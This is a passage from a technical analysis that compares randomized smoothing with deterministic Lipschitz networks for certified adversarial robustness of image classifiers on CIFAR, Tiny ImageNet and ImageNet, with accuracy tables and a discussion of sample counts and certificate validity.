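| CAT-RS, $\sigma=0.5$ | 1.0 | 38.5% → 17.5% | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.79 |

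Both families lose a similar proportion of their certified accuracy, roughly half in most rows. Clean accuracy falls by more than the share kept does in every row, though the difference is slight for LipNeXt with generated images (0.70 against 0.71).

On a logarithmic scale, where the two factors add up, lower clean accuracy accounts for about three fifths of LipNeXt's drop in certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 and three quarters of CAT-RS's drop at $\sigma=0.25$. Both families therefore lose certified accuracy mostly because 100 classes are harder to tell apart, and shorter certified radii account for the rest.

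The smoothed models generally keep more of their share, even at a slightly larger radius. The exception is plain Gaussian training, whose factor of 0.78 is close to LipNeXt's 0.76. Much of smoothing's advantage here may therefore come from losses such as SmoothAdv and CAT-RS, which train for large radii.

Abstentions distort this split because they count as failures at radius 0. They make the smoothed models' clean accuracy seem to fall more than it does and the share kept seem to fall less, but they don't affect the total fall.

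Adding classes reduces accuracy by a larger proportion when there is more noise. CAT-RS's accuracy at radius 0 on CIFAR-100 is 0.63 of its CIFAR-10 value at $\sigma=0.25$ and 0.57 at $\sigma=0.5$. Jeong and colleagues left out $\sigma=1.0$ on CIFAR-100 because every method reached only about 20% clean accuracy, compared with 41% to 47% on CIFAR-10.

The plain smoothing baseline can't provide such a split, because its network and noise level both differ between the two datasets.

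### Changing only the number of classes

CIFAR-100 has more classes than CIFAR-10 and fewer images per class. An experiment by Hu and colleagues comes closer to separating the effects of these two differences. They trained a billion-parameter LipNeXt on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, and a network of the same width and depth on all 1,000, with about the same number of images per class in both cases.

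| ImageNet classes | Clean accuracy | Certified at radius 1 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 51.7% | 30.0% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 40.2% | 21.1% | 52% |

With 2.5 times as many classes, certified accuracy falls to 0.70 of its earlier value. Clean accuracy falls to 0.78 of its earlier value and the share of clean accuracy kept falls to 0.90, so most of the loss again comes from lower clean accuracy. The network also has to fit 2.5 times as many images with the same number of parameters, which could explain part of the fall.

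Tiny ImageNet, which has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100 and the same number of images per class, seems to show a similar pattern. The 256-million-parameter LipNeXt has lower clean accuracy there (45.5%, against 57.4%), but its certified accuracy at radius 0.42 is 40% of its clean accuracy, compared with 39% on CIFAR-100. The larger images may help, because the same $\ell_2$ budget is spread over four times as many values.

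Smoothing has no clear lead on Tiny ImageNet. LipNeXt certifies 25.9% at radius 0.28, and the best smoothed ensemble by Sadig and colleagues certifies 26% at 0.3. The plain smoothing baseline reaches 28.0% at radius 0, well below LipNeXt's 35.0% at 0.14. Neither smoothed classifier was trained with a loss like CAT-RS's, so a stronger one might take a clear lead.

### Larger radii and ImageNet

Smoothing's advantage is largest on ImageNet at radius 1. SmoothAdv certified 45% of images in 2019 with a ResNet-50, which has about 26 million parameters, while LipNeXt certifies 22.4% with two billion parameters. The SmoothAdv figure comes from 500 images, so its sampling error is about four points in either direction, far too small to explain the 23-point gap.

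CAT-RS reaches 35% at the same radius, but this result isn't directly comparable with the 45% from 2019. Jeong and colleagues tested ImageNet only at $\sigma=1.0$, where SmoothAdv certifies 34%, while the 45% is the best result over several noise levels. Hu and colleagues note that diffusion denoisers have further improved smoothing's performance, so the present gap is probably wider than 23 points.

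At $\sigma=1.0$, smoothing stays slightly ahead of LipNeXt even when smoothing is measured at a larger radius. A network trained with plain Gaussian noise certifies 26% of ImageNet images at radius 1.5, and CAT-RS certifies 24% at radius 2.5, compared with LipNeXt's 22.4% at radius 1. Both differences are within sampling error.

Smoothing also leads at small radii. The original classifier by Cohen and colleagues certifies 49% of images at radius 0.5, and therefore at least 49% at radius 0.14, where the largest LipNeXt certifies 41.2%.

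Lipschitz networks keep improving on ImageNet as they get larger. On the 400-class subset, doubling LipNeXt's width from 1,024 to 2,048 raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 26.2%, and doubling the width again raised accuracy to 30.0%. Depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, going from 32 to 64 layers added 0.7 points, and going to 128 added nothing more.

Larger models alone seem unlikely to close the gap. On all 1,000 classes, doubling the model from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 1 by 1.3 points. At that rate, reaching 45% would take about 17 more doublings.

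The same $\ell_2$ radius also allows a smaller change per value on ImageNet than on CIFAR, because ImageNet images are larger. Spread evenly over a 224×224 image, a budget of 1 changes each value by about 0.66/255, almost the same as a budget of 36/255 on a CIFAR image. Radius 1 on ImageNet is small by this measure, but LipNeXt keeps only 55% of its clean accuracy at that radius, while CAT-RS keeps 80%. On CIFAR-100, LipNeXt keeps 77% at 36/255.

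A likely reason is that smoothing does not constrain the base network's layers, so it can use a standard architecture that already works well on ImageNet. A Lipschitz network has to learn the same 1,000 classes with a constraint on every layer.

### Both certificates on one network

The comparisons so far change both the network and the certificate. Another comparison applied smoothing and a deterministic bound to the same Lipschitz segmentation network, which labels every pixel of an image. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies per image to do better than the deterministic bound.

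A simple example shows why the number of copies matters. Suppose an image lies 0.28 from a flat decision boundary between two classes. The computed Lipschitz constant is 12% too high, so the deterministic certificate gives a radius of 0.25. With $\sigma=0.25$, the right class gets about 87% of the votes, and the certified radius at a failure probability of 0.001 is typically:

| Noisy copies | Smoothing radius | Deterministic radius |
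|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Unlimited | 0.28 | 0.25 |

Smoothing certifies a larger radius than the deterministic method somewhere above 1,000 copies. If the Lipschitz constant were exact, the deterministic radius would be 0.28 and smoothing could never exceed it. Smoothing needs fewer copies to overtake the deterministic certificate when the Lipschitz bound is looser, which is why it does so well on ordinary networks, whose computed constants are very large.

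*HyCAS* (2026) combines the two approaches. In any such combination, both certificates must cover the same classifier. Choosing the larger radius for each image is therefore invalid if the Lipschitz radius applies to the base network and the smoothing radius applies to its vote under noise.

Averaging scores instead of counting votes avoids this problem in principle. If a 1-Lipschitz network gives scores between 0 and 1, its average scores under noise are also 1-Lipschitz, and the smoothing bound applies to them. The Lipschitz radius and the smoothing radius then both hold for the averaged classifier, apart from sampling error, so the larger one is valid.

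### Does smoothing keep accuracy where deterministic methods lose it?

Two claims about these results need qualification: that smoothing keeps accuracy on small-margin data, and that deterministic methods do not.

Smoothing lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. The ordinary ResNet-110 tested by Barz and Denzler labels 73.9% of the test images correctly, while CAT-RS, which uses the same architecture, reaches 48.2% at radius 0. LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 57.4% without generated images, so the deterministic method loses less at radius 0.

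Deterministic methods can also keep a good deal of accuracy. When trained with generated images, LipNeXt certifies 55.2% of CIFAR-100 images at a radius of 0.14, more than any smoothed classifier tested by Jeong and colleagues certifies at any radius, including 0.

In both families, lower clean accuracy explains more of the fall from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 than small margins do. Smoothed classifiers do lose accuracy more slowly than adversarially trained ones as the radius grows, but this also happens on CIFAR-10, so it isn't specific to data with small margins.

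Under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the deterministic methods have the advantage on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, the deterministic AD-CERT certifies 65.08% and the smoothed CAT-RS 61.4%. To certify 8/255, a smoothed classifier needs an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.74, so its certified accuracy at 1.75 is a lower bound on its accuracy at 8/255. The table compares CAT-RS at $\sigma=0.5$ with the networks that Altstidl and colleagues trained for $\ell_\infty$.

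| Certified at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-RS, converted from $\ell_2$ | 20.6% | 8.6% | 0.42 |
| $\ell_\infty$-dist Net | 34.0% | 9.4% | 0.28 |
| SortNet, without dropout | 36.5% | 9.2% | 0.25 |
| SortNet, generated images | 41.8% | 17.3% | 0.41 |

When models train only on real images, the deterministic methods' lead over smoothing nearly disappears on CIFAR-100, which is the best support here for the idea that smoothing handles many classes better. However, SortNet normally needs dropout when it trains without generated images. With generated images, its certified accuracy falls no further than that of CAT-RS, and it certifies twice as many CIFAR-100 images as CAT-RS does.

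LipNeXt's best figures depend on generated images and on a filter pretrained with outside data. The CAT-RS figures use no extra data, and generated images or pretraining might well raise them. The fairest comparison is therefore between the rows without extra data, where smoothing leads at radii 0.28 and 0.42.

Smoothing requires much more computation at test time. LipNeXt has about 150 times as many parameters as the ResNet-110 used in CAT-RS. Even if the computation per pass grew in proportion to the number of parameters, 100,000 passes through the ResNet-110 would take roughly 660 times as much computation as one pass through LipNeXt.

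Fewer noisy copies of each image are often enough at small radii. The plain smoothing baseline certified 34.83% of CIFAR-100 images at radius 0 with 500 copies per image, and 34.75% with 10,000. Two methods that adapt the number of copies to each image used about 5,600 and 7,400 on average, with almost the same certified accuracy. These figures are for a failure probability of up to 25%, and a stricter limit would make small numbers of copies less useful.

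*RRISE* trains a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the vote over noisy copies of an image from the clean image in one pass. A calibration step then subtracts a fixed amount from the predicted top-class probability to allow for the surrogate's errors. The method certifies 33.9% of CIFAR-100 images at radius 0, 0.8 percentage points less than sampling. Preparing the surrogate takes about as much computation as certifying 50,000 images with 10,000 noisy copies each.

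The surrogate's guarantee is weaker than an ordinary smoothing certificate. Its 75% confidence is an average over images drawn from the same distribution as the calibration images, and attacked images don't come from that distribution. The certificate also guarantees only that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same within the radius, but the system returns the surrogate's answer, which an attacker might be able to change.

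Smoothing certificates can be wrong, and Hu and colleagues argue that even a false-positive rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. For most images, lowering that rate would not take many more noisy copies, although they argue it would. With 100,000 copies, $\sigma=0.25$ and 90% of the votes for the right class, reducing the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million shrinks the certified radius only from 0.316 to 0.314. For a unanimous vote, it falls from 0.95 to 0.91.
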